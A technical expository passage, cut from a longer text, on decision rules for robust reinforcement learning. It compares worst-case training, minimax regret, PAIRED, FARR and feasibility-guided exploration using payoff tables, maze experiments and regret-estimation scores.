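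Minimizing the largest regret can still produce ties. If Party yielded 5 in Doomed, Steady and Build would both have a largest regret of 5, although Build is better in Ordinary and no worse in Doomed. A planner that minimizes regret should therefore also break ties in favour of policies that no other policy dominates.

### Acts that change the choice without being chosen

Regret compares each act with the best one available, so it depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose the agent in version 2 can also build a shelter, which yields 0 in Ordinary and 9 in Doomed.

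| Act | Regret in Ordinary | Regret in Doomed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Build | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Party | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Shelter | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Without Shelter, the rule picks Build. With Shelter, it picks Party, although the payoffs of Build and Party have not changed and the agent does not build the shelter. The agent has reason to take Doomed more seriously once it can do something about it, but switching from Build to Party is an odd response.

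If the agent can randomize, it no longer parties. It chooses Build with probability 10/19 and Shelter with probability 9/19, which limits its regret to about 4.7. But randomizing does not always remove the problem. If one act yields 10 in Ordinary and 0 in Doomed, and a second yields 9 and 5, the agent picks the second with probability 5/6. Adding a third act that yields 0 in Ordinary and 6 in Doomed makes the agent always pick the second, even though it never picks the third.

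The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. He thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The worst-case rule satisfies it, because a policy's lowest value does not depend on which other policies are available. Manski notes that some modern decision theorists agree with Chernoff, while the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that such principles cannot settle the matter apart from the context of the decision.

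Manski replies that breaking the principle matters only if it leads to worse results. If minimax regret selects a single act, no other act dominates it, and if several acts tie, at least one of them is generally undominated. Party is undominated in the example with Shelter, since it does better than Build in Doomed.

This fairly answers the charge of inconsistency, but avoiding dominated acts is a low standard. The worst-case rule meets it too whenever it selects a single act, as when it picks Party in the original version 2. Manski's reply therefore shows only that switching from Build to Party is not a plain mistake, not that it is sensible. For an artificial agent, the available acts depend partly on what its designers give it. If they gave a regret-minimizing robot a new tool, the robot might start using its other tools differently without ever using the new one.

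## Training against an adversary that builds unsolvable mazes

Planners can calculate regret when they have a list of possible models. A robot that learns by trial and error in a simulator usually has no such list, because friction, weights and obstacles can vary in too many ways to list. Its designers can instead train a second program to search for conditions in which the robot does badly. This is called adversarial training, and the second program takes the place of the imaginary opponent in the worst-case rule.

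### An adversary that earns reward from failure

An early example is *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushed them. One robot hops on a single leg while the adversary pushes its foot. At every step, the robot receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the adversary does best by minimizing the robot's total reward. The robot trains for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against a fixed robot, and the two keep alternating. If the adversary never changed, the robot might learn to counter only that adversary's pattern of pushes.

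Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task. On four of the five tasks, robots trained against an adversary scored higher on average than robots trained normally, even when nothing pushed them in the test. The fifth task was so easy that both did well. However, they limited the adversary's strength, and they acknowledge that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from succeeding.

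Limiting an adversary's strength is simple when the adversary applies forces to the robot, but harder when the adversary designs the robot's surroundings. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that looks for a goal in a 13-by-13 maze and sees only a 5-by-5 patch at a time. A builder program places the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls. The agent earns 1 − 0.9M/T if it reaches the goal after M of the T steps allowed, and 0 if it never reaches it. If the builder's reward is the negative of the agent's, the builder does best by sealing off the goal. With the goal in a corner, this takes only two walls, because the agent cannot move diagonally.

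The agent then has nothing to learn from. After each attempt, a common type of learning algorithm changes the policy's adjustable parameters w in proportion to

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

where R is the return (the total reward), b is the return the agent expected, and the last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. In a sealed maze, R is always 0. Once the agent expects 0 as well, the change is 0 whatever the agent did. Searching for the goal, walking in circles and standing still all tie, like the three acts in version 1 of the payoff table. A planner could still break such a tie in favour of a good policy, but a learner that has never reached a goal may not have a good policy to choose.

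Worst-case training can also leave a mistaken aim uncorrected. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that usually finds cheese in the corner of a maze and learns to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. An adversary could correct this by moving the cheese. But if some mazes offer very little reward even to a perfect mouse, a worst-case adversary can keep choosing those instead.

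### A second agent in the same maze

Dennis and colleagues' alternative is PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It adds a second agent, the antagonist, to the agent the designers want to train, the protagonist. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The builder lays out a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
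4. The builder learns to increase this estimate, while both agents learn to do better in the maze.

Dennis and colleagues tried training the agents on the maze's own reward and on a reward based on regret. The maze's own reward produced more complex behaviour, probably because the regret estimate was noisy.

The table compares the builder's rewards in worst-case training and in PAIRED, with a limit of 250 steps. In the second and third mazes, only the antagonist finds the goal.

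| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Builder's reward, worst-case training | Builder's reward, PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 10 steps away | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Goal 25 steps away | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Goal 100 steps away | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In worst-case training, a sealed maze always gives the builder the maximum reward, however skilled the protagonist becomes. In PAIRED, a sealed maze gives the builder no reward, because both agents fail and their losses cancel out in the regret. The builder also gets more reward for the 25-step maze than for the 100-step one, which gives it an incentive to choose the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the builder has to find a harder one.

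### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects policies that succeed wherever success is possible, if three conditions hold:

- Every return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and the worst success is better than the best failure.
- The gap between them, C = S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread of the successes, S_max − S_min, and larger than the spread of the failures, F_max − F_min.
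- At least one policy succeeds in every environment where any policy can.

A policy that meets the third condition succeeds wherever success is possible, as does the best policy, so its regret there is at most the spread of the successes. In the remaining environments both policies fail, and its regret is at most the spread of the failures. Its largest regret is therefore below C. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least C there, because it earns at most F_max when it could have earned at least S_min. Minimax regret therefore never selects such a policy.

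The worst-case rule offers no such guarantee. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, a return of 75 or more counts as a success. Policy A earns 0 in both of two environments, while policy B earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The worst-case rule picks A, which never succeeds, because its worst return is one point higher than B's, much as it picks Party in version 2. The largest regret is 100 for A and 1 for B, so minimizing the largest regret would select B.

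Maximizing the average can fail too. Suppose one policy earns 75 in each of five environments, and five others each fail in a different environment, earning 0 there and 100 in the other four. The first policy always succeeds, but its average is 75 and theirs is 80. Minimax regret selects the first policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

The theorem does not cover the mazes, however. Ignoring discounting, a success is worth between 0.1 and almost 1, and a failure is worth 0. The spread of the successes is therefore about 0.9, while the gap between a failure and the worst success is only 0.1. A policy that minimizes the largest regret could give up on a maze with a very long route if this made it faster in other mazes. With a reward of 1 − 0.4M/T, the gap would be 0.6 and the spread at most 0.4, which meets the second condition. The third condition can fail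 when the agent cannot tell which environment it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training may then stall.

### Why the builder and the antagonist have to cooperate

PAIRED would produce a minimax regret policy if training reached a suitable Nash equilibrium, a state in which no program can gain by changing its own policy alone. Dennis and colleagues also assume coordination, meaning that the builder and the antagonist could not gain by changing their policies together. The two can then be treated as one player whose gain is the protagonist's loss. By the standard minimax theorem for such two-player games, the protagonist's policy minimizes its largest possible regret.

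For the case without coordination, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so at equilibrium the estimated regret cannot be above 0 in the environment the builder has chosen. If it were above 0 in another environment, the builder would switch to that one.

This guarantee is weak if the antagonist is incompetent. Suppose that in version 1 of the payoff table, both agents choose Party and the builder chooses Doomed. Neither agent can gain by changing its act, since every act earns 0 in Doomed. The builder cannot gain by switching to Ordinary, because both agents would earn 3 there and the estimated regret would still be 0. This is an equilibrium, although Party's true regret in Ordinary is 7. The builder and the antagonist can leave it only by switching together, to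 Ordinary and Build. Two untrained agents in a sealed maze are in the same position, so paralysis can return even when the builder's reward is regret.

Dennis and colleagues saw something similar in practice with a builder that went through the maze square by square and chose what to put in each. Its agents learned to solve mazes with an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version they adopted. They suspect that the untrained builder produced mostly impossible mazes, so the agents learned nothing from them and the builder had no regret to learn from. They also tried replacing the fixed antagonist with whichever agent was doing best, which makes coordination impossible, but the results were worse.

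Training may also never reach an equilibrium. In version 2, if the protagonist chooses Build, the builder does best by choosing Doomed and the antagonist by choosing Party. If the protagonist then switches to Party, the builder does best with Ordinary and the antagonist with Build, and the cycle can start again. In equilibrium, the protagonist chooses Build with probability 7/8, but programs that keep reacting to each other's latest move may not settle there.

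Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED is unlikely to converge, because both sides are neural networks and the known guarantees for simpler games do not apply. In their method, the adversary has a fixed list of environments and adjusts only how often each one appears. It receives a bonus for spreading its choices across the list and learns much faster than the agent. They prove that this process reaches a point where neither side can improve much by a small change. The guarantee is only local, and they relaxed some of its assumptions in their experiments to get better results. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three test domains.

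### The original experiments and a later retest

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with worst-case training and with training on random mazes. They trained agents from five random seeds per method and gave each agent ten attempts at mazes it had never seen. The table shows the success rates on two difficult human-designed mazes.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
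| Worst-case builder | 10% | 0% |
| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |

In another experiment, a one-legged hopping robot trained against an adversary that twisted its joints. The adversary's maximum strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training and stayed there. Under worst-case training, the robot's reward then fell to zero and remained at zero. With PAIRED, the adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot coped better with changes in mass and friction.

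PAIRED originally outperformed training on random mazes. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) retested it in a newer implementation and found that the two did about equally well. In the retest, agents trained on random mazes solved a labyrinth in 51% of attempts and a standard maze in 99%, so the earlier failures probably had a lot to do with how the agents learned. The retest did not include worst-case training.

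PAIRED did extremely poorly when some mazes had a locked door and the agent first had to fetch a key. The antagonist trains on the same mazes as the protagonist, so it is likely to lack the same skills. If neither can use the key, both earn 0 and the estimated regret is 0, even though the maze is solvable. The builder then gets no more reward for this maze than for an unsolvable one.

### Estimating regret from the agent's own record

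Many current methods have no antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own attempts. In prioritized level replay, for example, a program generates random environments, or levels, gives each a score, and has the agent practise more often on those with high scores. The two most common scores are positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC):

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max(A_t,\, 0), \qquad \text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

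Here V(s_t) is the return the agent predicts at step t, A_t is how much better events after that step turned out than predicted, and R_max is the highest return the agent has earned on the level.

To see how these scores relate to true regret, suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that the agent always predicts its true chance of success, p. A success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p and happens with probability p, so PVL averages p(1 − p). If the agent has solved the level at least once, MaxMC is 1 − p, which is the true regret.

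| Level | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Solved 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are correctly 0 for a sealed level, but they are also 0 for a solvable level the agent has never solved, where the true regret is highest. An agent cannot tell from its own failures whether a disaster was unavoidable or it has not yet learned to avert it.

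In practice, estimates of regret are much less accurate. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two of them, MaxMC and PVL, on 2,500 levels for a simulated robot that senses obstacles with a laser scanner. They compared both scores with "learnability", defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability but often gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. True regret worked well as a score in settings simple enough to calculate it, so Rutherford and colleagues attribute the poor results to the estimates rather than the theory.

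Later work found errors in the other direction. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, trained agents on randomly generated physics puzzles. In the most complex puzzles, PVL stayed high on levels the agent rarely solved. The agent's predictions also became worse at ranking outcomes as training went on. Limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it learned to predict returns largely preserved the ranking and raised the success rate, without any change to the rule for choosing levels. Some of the problems with regret-based training may therefore come from the learner.

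*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that misestimated regret can also lead the environment generator to concentrate on tasks where the agent did badly by chance.

### Newer estimates

Mead and colleagues propose a score called maximized negative advantage (MNA) to find moments when the agent's prospects got worse. Suppose the agent's predicted return is 0.3 at the start of a maze, rises to 0.8 when the agent sees the key and drops to 0.1 after the agent walks past it. In its simplest form, MNA counts the drop from 0.8 to 0.1 as a regret of 0.7. PVL excludes this drop because it counts only outcomes that are better than predicted.

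If the predictions are accurate and the maze involves no chance, the best policy could earn at least the highest reward predicted along the path. But if the predictions are too optimistic, a sealed maze may appear to offer a large reward that the agent missed. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved. This removes impossible levels and solvable ones that are still too hard for the agent.

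The table shows average success rates on unseen test levels in their experiments, with eight training runs per method. The methods in the first three rows use prioritized level replay. In Sokoban, the agent has to push boxes into storage places.

| How the program chooses training levels | Plain mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
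| MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| At random | 76% | 52% | 0% |

In the mazes with a key, replay with PVL or MaxMC did much worse than choosing levels at random, so using a poor estimate of regret can be worse than using none. In Sokoban, most random levels are impossible because one unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. Agents trained on random levels there solved none of the test levels. MNA is not always the best score. With a different method, which makes small changes to high-scoring levels, MaxMC reached 51% in Sokoban and MNA reached 21%.

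Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, argue that PVL captures the error in the agent's estimate of value but misses the other two parts of regret, the immediate reward lost by a poor action and the loss of future value. They add a term for how badly a learned model predicts what happens next. In one test on 12 mazes, this raised the average success rate from 60% to 70%, although results varied enough between runs that the difference could be due to chance. The new term could also bring back an old problem, because a disaster that is unavoidable and hard to predict would raise the score even though no policy could do better.

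Some researchers want to replace regret altogether. *PACE* (2026) argues that regret measures what an agent could eventually gain from a level rather than what it can learn now. PACE instead scores levels by how much training on them changes the policy's parameters. A sealed maze should score close to 0, because an agent that never earns a reward there gets little training signal.

Imperfect estimates of regret can still be useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to minimax regret also performs well when a misleading cue, such as the cheese's usual location, stops working. If the adversary falls somewhat short of finding the largest regret, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to that shortfall. In their experiments, training based on estimated regret produced fewer agents with the wrong aim than training on random levels, but it did not always find a minimax regret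 policy.

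## Training on unreachable goals: agents that never try or jump into lava

A sealed maze produces no regret because every policy earns 0 in it. In many tasks, though, a failed attempt reduces the agent's reward, so when the goal is unreachable, an agent earns more by giving up at once than by trying and failing.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes how a warehouse robot could end up training on unreachable goals. Its designers cannot predict every layout and object it will meet, so they let an adversary vary the simulated warehouse freely. The adversary can then put items out of reach or block a hallway forever. Two small games show what an agent learns from such an adversary.

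### The locked cabinet

In one game, an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets. The left one is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The agent cannot see where the bowl is and decides only whether to try to get it. A failed attempt brings a penalty. In real use the bowl will always be in a cabinet that opens, so the agent should always try. The table shows the game with illustrative payoffs.

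| Act | Bowl on the left | Bowl in the middle | Bowl on the right (locked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Don't try | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest payoff is −1 for trying and 0 for not trying, so an agent following the worst-case rule never tries. Any penalty for failure, however small, causes this status-quo paralysis. If failure carried no penalty, the two acts would tie in the worst case, and breaking the tie in favour of undominated policies would be enough to make the agent try.

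Minimizing regret helps here, but the locked cabinet still affects the agent's choice. The largest regret is 1 for trying and 2 for not trying, so an agent that cannot randomize tries. An agent that can randomize tries only two thirds of the time. If the penalty for failure were 5 instead of 1, the largest regret of trying would rise to 5, and the agent that cannot randomize would stop trying because of the locked cabinet, which will never hold the bowl.

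### A goal in the lava

The other game, Lava World, takes place on a 5-by-5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary picks a square for the goal, and the agent sees its own position but not the goal. Each step that does not reach the goal gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of −15, even if the goal is there.

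If the goal is in lava, an agent that searches the platform until time runs out loses 20, while one that jumps into the lava at once loses about 15. Suppose searching finds a goal on the platform with an average loss of 5.

| Behaviour | Goal on the platform | Goal in lava |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −5 | −20 |
| Jump at once | −15 | −15 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent jumps into the lava, which saves 5 points when the goal is unreachable and loses 10 when it is reachable. This is the same recklessness as choosing Party in version 2 of the payoff table. Lanier and colleagues found that an adversary in worst-case training learned to put every goal in lava, and that the agent learned to jump in immediately.

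The size of the penalty for lava determines whether the agent jumps in or never tries to reach a goal. If the penalty were 25, the agent would have no reason to jump. But if every goal was in lava, it would be penalized 20 whether it searched the platform or stood still, so it would have no reason to search either. The size of the penalty also matters in some methods of learning from recorded data, which stop an episode at a fixed penalty.

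Agents trained on random goals also learned to jump, because most of the available squares were lava. If a share p of the goals is in lava, the average penalty for searching is 5(1 − p) + 20p, which exceeds the penalty of 15 for jumping when p is above two thirds. Jumping is then the best policy in training, but the designers cared about the case where the goal is always reachable.

Regret training, the idea behind PAIRED, did better. When the goal is on the platform, jumping has a large regret, so the adversary put most goals there. It still put some in lava, because a searching agent loses about 5 more there than one that jumps at once, so the loss doesn't cancel out of the regret, although it would in a sealed maze.

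Regret also ranks the reachable goals differently. Suppose the agent takes 6 steps to find a goal that was 1 step away, and 7 steps to find one that was 4 steps away. Every step except the one that reaches the goal adds a penalty of 1, so the total penalties are 5 and 6. An agent that knew the locations would have had penalties of 0 and 3, so the regrets are 5 and 3. A regret adversary would therefore choose the nearby goal, while a worst-case adversary would choose the distant one. As a result, the regret-trained agent did not achieve the lowest possible worst-case penalty among reachable goals. This is a drawback only for designers who care more about the total penalty than about missed opportunities.

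### Counting only feasible environments

The repair that Lanier and colleagues propose is Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning, or FARR. It keeps the worst-case rule but applies it only to environments in which success is possible. The designers choose a threshold λ, and an environment M is feasible if V*(M), the best value any policy can reach there, is at least λ. The agent then solves

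$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{M \in U:\; V^*(M) \ge \lambda} V(\pi, M)$$

In Lava World, λ is −10. An agent that knows where the goal is can reach it with a total penalty of less than 10 if it is on the platform, but at least 15 if it is in lava, so only goals on the platform count.

The designers usually do not know in advance which environments are feasible, so FARR allows the adversary to choose any environment but changes the payoffs:

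$$V_\lambda(\pi, M) = \begin{cases} V(\pi, M) & \text{if } V^*(M) \ge \lambda \\ C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The adversary tries to minimize this number, so a large C penalizes it for choosing an infeasible environment. If C exceeds the most the agent could earn, any feasible environment is better for the adversary than any infeasible one, whatever the agent does. The adversary therefore never chooses an infeasible environment in equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues use this argument to prove that an equilibrium of the penalized game is also an equilibrium of the game restricted to feasible environments.

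In the cabinet game, λ is 1 and C is 500. With the illustrative payoffs, the locked cabinet now gives 500 whether or not the agent tries. The adversary puts the bowl in the middle cabinet instead, and the agent always tries.

In both versions of the payoff table, a threshold of 5 excludes Doomed, where no act earns more than 1. Only Ordinary remains, so FARR picks Build. Unlike tie-breaking, FARR doesn't need an exact tie, so it would also pick Build if Party scored 0.01 or 4.9 in Doomed.

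### Two growing populations

In Lava World, the agent has to randomize its search, because if it always checked the left side of the platform first, the adversary would put the goal on the right. When the agent, the adversary and the policy that estimates V* simply trained together, their behaviour kept cycling in this way. Under both FARR and PAIRED, the agent's worst average reward on reachable goals never rose above −9.

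Lanier and colleagues therefore use a method called Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which keeps old strategies instead of replacing them. It maintains one population of agent policies and one of environments, and repeats these steps:

1. Find an equilibrium between the two populations, as a mixture of policies and a mixture of environments.
2. Train a new policy against the current mixture of environments and add it to the population.
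3. Add three random environments. For each one, train a separate policy on that environment alone to estimate V*.
4. Run the new pairs of policies and environments to fill in the missing payoffs, with C wherever the estimate of V* is below λ.

After training, the agent draws one policy from the final mixture at the start of each episode. In theory, the mixtures approach an equilibrium of the full game as the populations grow. Nothing the agent does affects C, so new policies can train on the ordinary reward, and the penalty matters only when the program calculates the mixtures.

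In Lava World, this method produced an agent that searched for the goal and achieved the best worst-case reward on reachable goals. Under the ordinary worst-case objective, the agent still jumped into the lava even when trained with PSRO, a better algorithm, so the fault lay in the objective.

### Results on three simulated robots

The larger experiments used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, which have to move forward while the adversary pushes them horizontally along their track. The adversary sets two numbers, α and β, that determine how often pushes of each strength and direction occur, but it does not choose each push. Some settings produce weak pushes that tend to cancel out. Others produce a force close to the maximum of 100 in the same direction at every step, which makes it almost impossible for the robot to earn reward.

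For each robot, Lanier and colleagues tried three thresholds: −1,000, 0 and 1,000 for HalfCheetah, and 200, 400 and 600 for the other two. The worst-case adversary always chose infeasibly strong pushes at every threshold, and the agents trained against it failed to learn. The FARR adversary chose some settings well inside the feasible range and others at its edge. FARR gave robust results at every threshold, while random training and regret training did so only in some cases, such as Hopper at 600.

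This comparison favours FARR because it measures the lowest reward over feasible environments, which is what FARR maximizes. Regret training also doesn't receive λ. The experiments are still informative because FARR had to estimate which environments were feasible, and its estimates were good enough to exclude the infeasible ones.

Checking the results took a lot of computing. To map the feasible settings, Lanier and colleagues tested 11 values of α and 11 of β, and trained seven policies for each of the 121 combinations. Each HalfCheetah policy trained for 7 million steps, for a total of nearly 6 billion simulated steps. With six adjustable numbers instead of two, testing 11 values of each would require about 1.8 million combinations.

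FARR doesn't need the full map, but three of the four policies it trains in each round serve only to estimate feasibility. It also finds new environments by random search, which Lanier and colleagues list as a limitation. If only one environment in a million is both feasible and dangerous, the search will probably miss it.

### Who sets the threshold?

Designers can sometimes choose λ from what they know about the task. If every delivery a robot could complete is worth at least 10, they can set λ to 10. Lanier and colleagues suggest using the lowest average reward that an ideal agent would receive in any environment it will meet in practice. When nobody knows this number, they recommend limiting the adversary by hand in simple tasks. In complicated tasks, they think it may be easier to try different values of λ, a single number, than to write a long list of limits and exceptions.

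Researchers still commonly set limits by hand. *UACER* (2025), which trains robots against an adversary that applies forces, adjusted the adversary's strength separately for each task and capped it to prevent "catastrophic policy collapse".

In version 2 of the payoff table, the rule chooses Build when the threshold λ is above 1 and at most 10. At 1 or below, Doomed counts as feasible and the rule goes back to choosing Party. Above 10, neither scenario is feasible, so every act receives C in both, all three tie, and the agent is paralyzed again. The equivalence proof excludes this case by assuming that at least one environment is feasible.

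A threshold also discards partial successes. Suppose again that Steady includes supplies and scores 4 in Doomed. The rule picks Steady when λ is 4, but when λ is 4.01 it drops Doomed and picks Build, which scores 0 there. Similarly, a car closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away must brake at 4 metres per second squared to avoid a crash. If snow allows only 2, a crash is certain, but full braking would still halve its energy. A designer who counts only whether the car crashes will classify this scenario as hopeless, and training will never teach the car to brake in it.

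Feasibility also differs from probability. FARR excludes Doomed because no act does well there, even if Doomed is likely. In version 2, an agent that maximized its average payoff and thought Doomed 90% likely would pick Party, by 1.2 to 1, whereas FARR would pick Build. FARR also keeps any scenario that some policy can handle, however unlikely.

Even when every environment in a set is feasible, no single policy may reach the threshold in all of them. Suppose the agent in version 2 can also build the shelter from the discussion of regret, which earns 0 in Ordinary and 9 in Doomed. With λ at 5, both scenarios are now feasible, so Doomed counts again. An agent that cannot randomize goes back to Party, as if the shelter were not there. One that can randomize mixes Build and Shelter and guarantees about 4.7, which is still below the threshold. Either agent could reach the threshold in both scenarios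 if it knew which one it faced.

### When a survivable scenario looks hopeless

Nobody can observe V*(M) directly, so FARR estimates it by training a policy in M for a limited time. That policy may fail to find a solution that exists. Suppose success requires 20 correct choices in a row between two options. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, so with 100,000 attempts there is a 91% chance that it never succeeds. FARR would then treat the environment as infeasible, so the adversary would avoid it and the agent would never train in it. After deployment, a disaster that the agent could have learned to survive could destroy it.

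In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to FARR because some hard environments become solvable only after an agent has learned from easier ones. A fresh policy trained on a hard environment alone is therefore especially likely to fail. Training each of these policies for longer would help but would leave less computing time for testing other environments.

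The opposite error, in which the program classes a hopeless environment as feasible, is also dangerous because an adversary needs only one such environment. If the program misclassified a single lava square in Lava World, the adversary could put the goal there every time, and the agent would again learn to jump into the lava. Lowering λ to avoid discarding survivable scenarios makes this error more likely.

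### Practising the cases that look hopeless

So and colleagues propose a different way to handle the uncertainty, called Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE). Their agents have to avoid unsafe states, such as a collision with another car, under conditions that vary, such as starting position or road surface. FGE aims to find the largest set of conditions under which a policy can always stay safe, and to find that policy. The policy may depend on the conditions, which avoids the problem with the shelter, where the agent did not know its scenario.

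The method uses an asymmetry in the evidence. If the simulation involves no chance, one safe run proves that the conditions are survivable. A failed run proves nothing, because a better policy might have succeeded. FGE therefore keeps a permanent list of conditions that some policy has survived during training. It trains a classifier on a mixture of this list and the results of recent runs. For conditions θ, the classifier should learn the value

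$$q(\theta) = \frac{\alpha\, d(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, \rho(\theta)\, p(\theta)}{\alpha\, d(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, \rho(\theta)}$$

where d(θ) is how often θ appears in draws from the list, ρ(θ) is how often it appears in recent runs, p(θ) is the current policy's success rate there, and α is the share of examples from the list. For impossible conditions, d and p are both 0, so q is 0. For conditions that appear equally often in both sources, with α = 0.5 and a current success rate of 20%, q is 0.6. This is above the cutoff of 0.5, so the classifier still counts the conditions as feasible even though the current policy usually fails. A real classifier only approximates these values, so it can still make mistakes.

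FARR's adversary avoids conditions that seem infeasible, whereas FGE trains mostly on them. In the FGE experiments, 88% of training episodes started from conditions that the classifier rated infeasible, 10% from previously solved conditions on which the policy later did badly, and 2% from the original distribution.

One test task shows why this helps. An agent falls down a map and has to steer around obstacles. The start is easy 90% of the time, impossible 9.99% of the time, and hard but survivable 0.01% of the time. With random training, a hard start comes up once in 10,000 episodes. Once the classifier labels the easy starts as feasible, FGE draws most of its episodes from the remaining 10%, so a hard start comes up about once in 1,100. Nearly all the other episodes go to impossible starts. That wastes computing time in a simulator, but a physical robot could not withstand so many crashes.

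On the simulated robots, So and colleagues report that FGE covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method they tested, in a comparison that included FARR and PAIRED. In a task where a hopping robot may start over a narrow gap between two platforms, FGE gradually shifted a third of its episodes to the gap and eventually learned to recover from it. Without practice on seemingly infeasible conditions, FGE's coverage was considerably lower.

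In the same tests, worst-case training was second only to FGE in three of five tasks on conditions that random training never solved. But it also lost more than any other method on conditions that random training could handle, which fits the worry that an adversary's hardest cases displace the ordinary ones from training.

So and colleagues, however, counted conditions as feasible only if at least one tested method survived them. Survivable conditions in which every method failed did not lower any score, so an agent that covered 100% of the "feasible" conditions might still fail in others that a better agent could survive.

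FGE also depends on outcomes not being random. If a robot can slip at random, one safe run may be luck, so designers have to decide what probability of survival counts as feasible and test for it. To rule out a survival rate below 95% with the usual 5% chance of error, they would need 59 safe runs in a row under the same conditions with the same policy.

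## Training that stalls on regret no agent can reduce

A disaster that affects all policies equally adds nothing to any policy's regret. Regret remains, however, if the agent could do well but cannot find out how in time. Suppose a lock opens with one of two codes and jams after a wrong one. An agent that has to guess will have some regret on average, because the right code would have opened the lock. This regret is irreducible, meaning no policy can remove it, because the agent cannot tell which environment it is in. In version 2 of the payoff table, even the best mixture of Build and Party leaves an irreducible regret of 7/8, because the agent cannot see whether it is in Ordinary or Doomed.

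Irreducible regret does little harm when it is small, but when it is the largest regret anywhere, it dominates training much as Doomed dominates the worst-case rule.

### Two mazes that look the same

Beukman and colleagues show this with T-mazes, where the agent has to turn left or right and cannot see which arm holds the goal. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. If the agent turns left with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) when the goal is on the left and 2q when it is on the right. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 1/2, where both are 1, so no policy has lower worst-case regret than choosing a direction at random with equal probability.

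The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent gets a reward of up to 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Even an agent that never moves has a regret of at most 0.9 there. The adversary therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes, with the goal on each side half the time. The agent has nothing more to learn from these and gets no practice on ordinary mazes, where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

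A better learning algorithm would not help, because the objective itself is indifferent. For any policy π that tosses a coin in the T-mazes,

$$\max_M \text{Regret}(\pi, M) = \max\{1.0,\ \text{largest regret of } \pi \text{ in ordinary mazes}\} = 1.0$$

An agent that solves every ordinary maze ties with one that stands still in all of them, just as Build and Party tie under the worst-case rule in version 1. Raising the reward in ordinary mazes to 1.1 would change little. The adversary would choose ordinary mazes until the agent solved about 9% of them. The agent's regret there would then have fallen to 1.0, and the adversary would have no reason to prefer them to T-mazes.

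### Solving the game again on what is left

As a remedy, Beukman and colleagues propose solving a series of regret games. An agent's history is everything it has seen and done so far.

1. Find an equilibrium between the agent and an adversary that may choose any environment.
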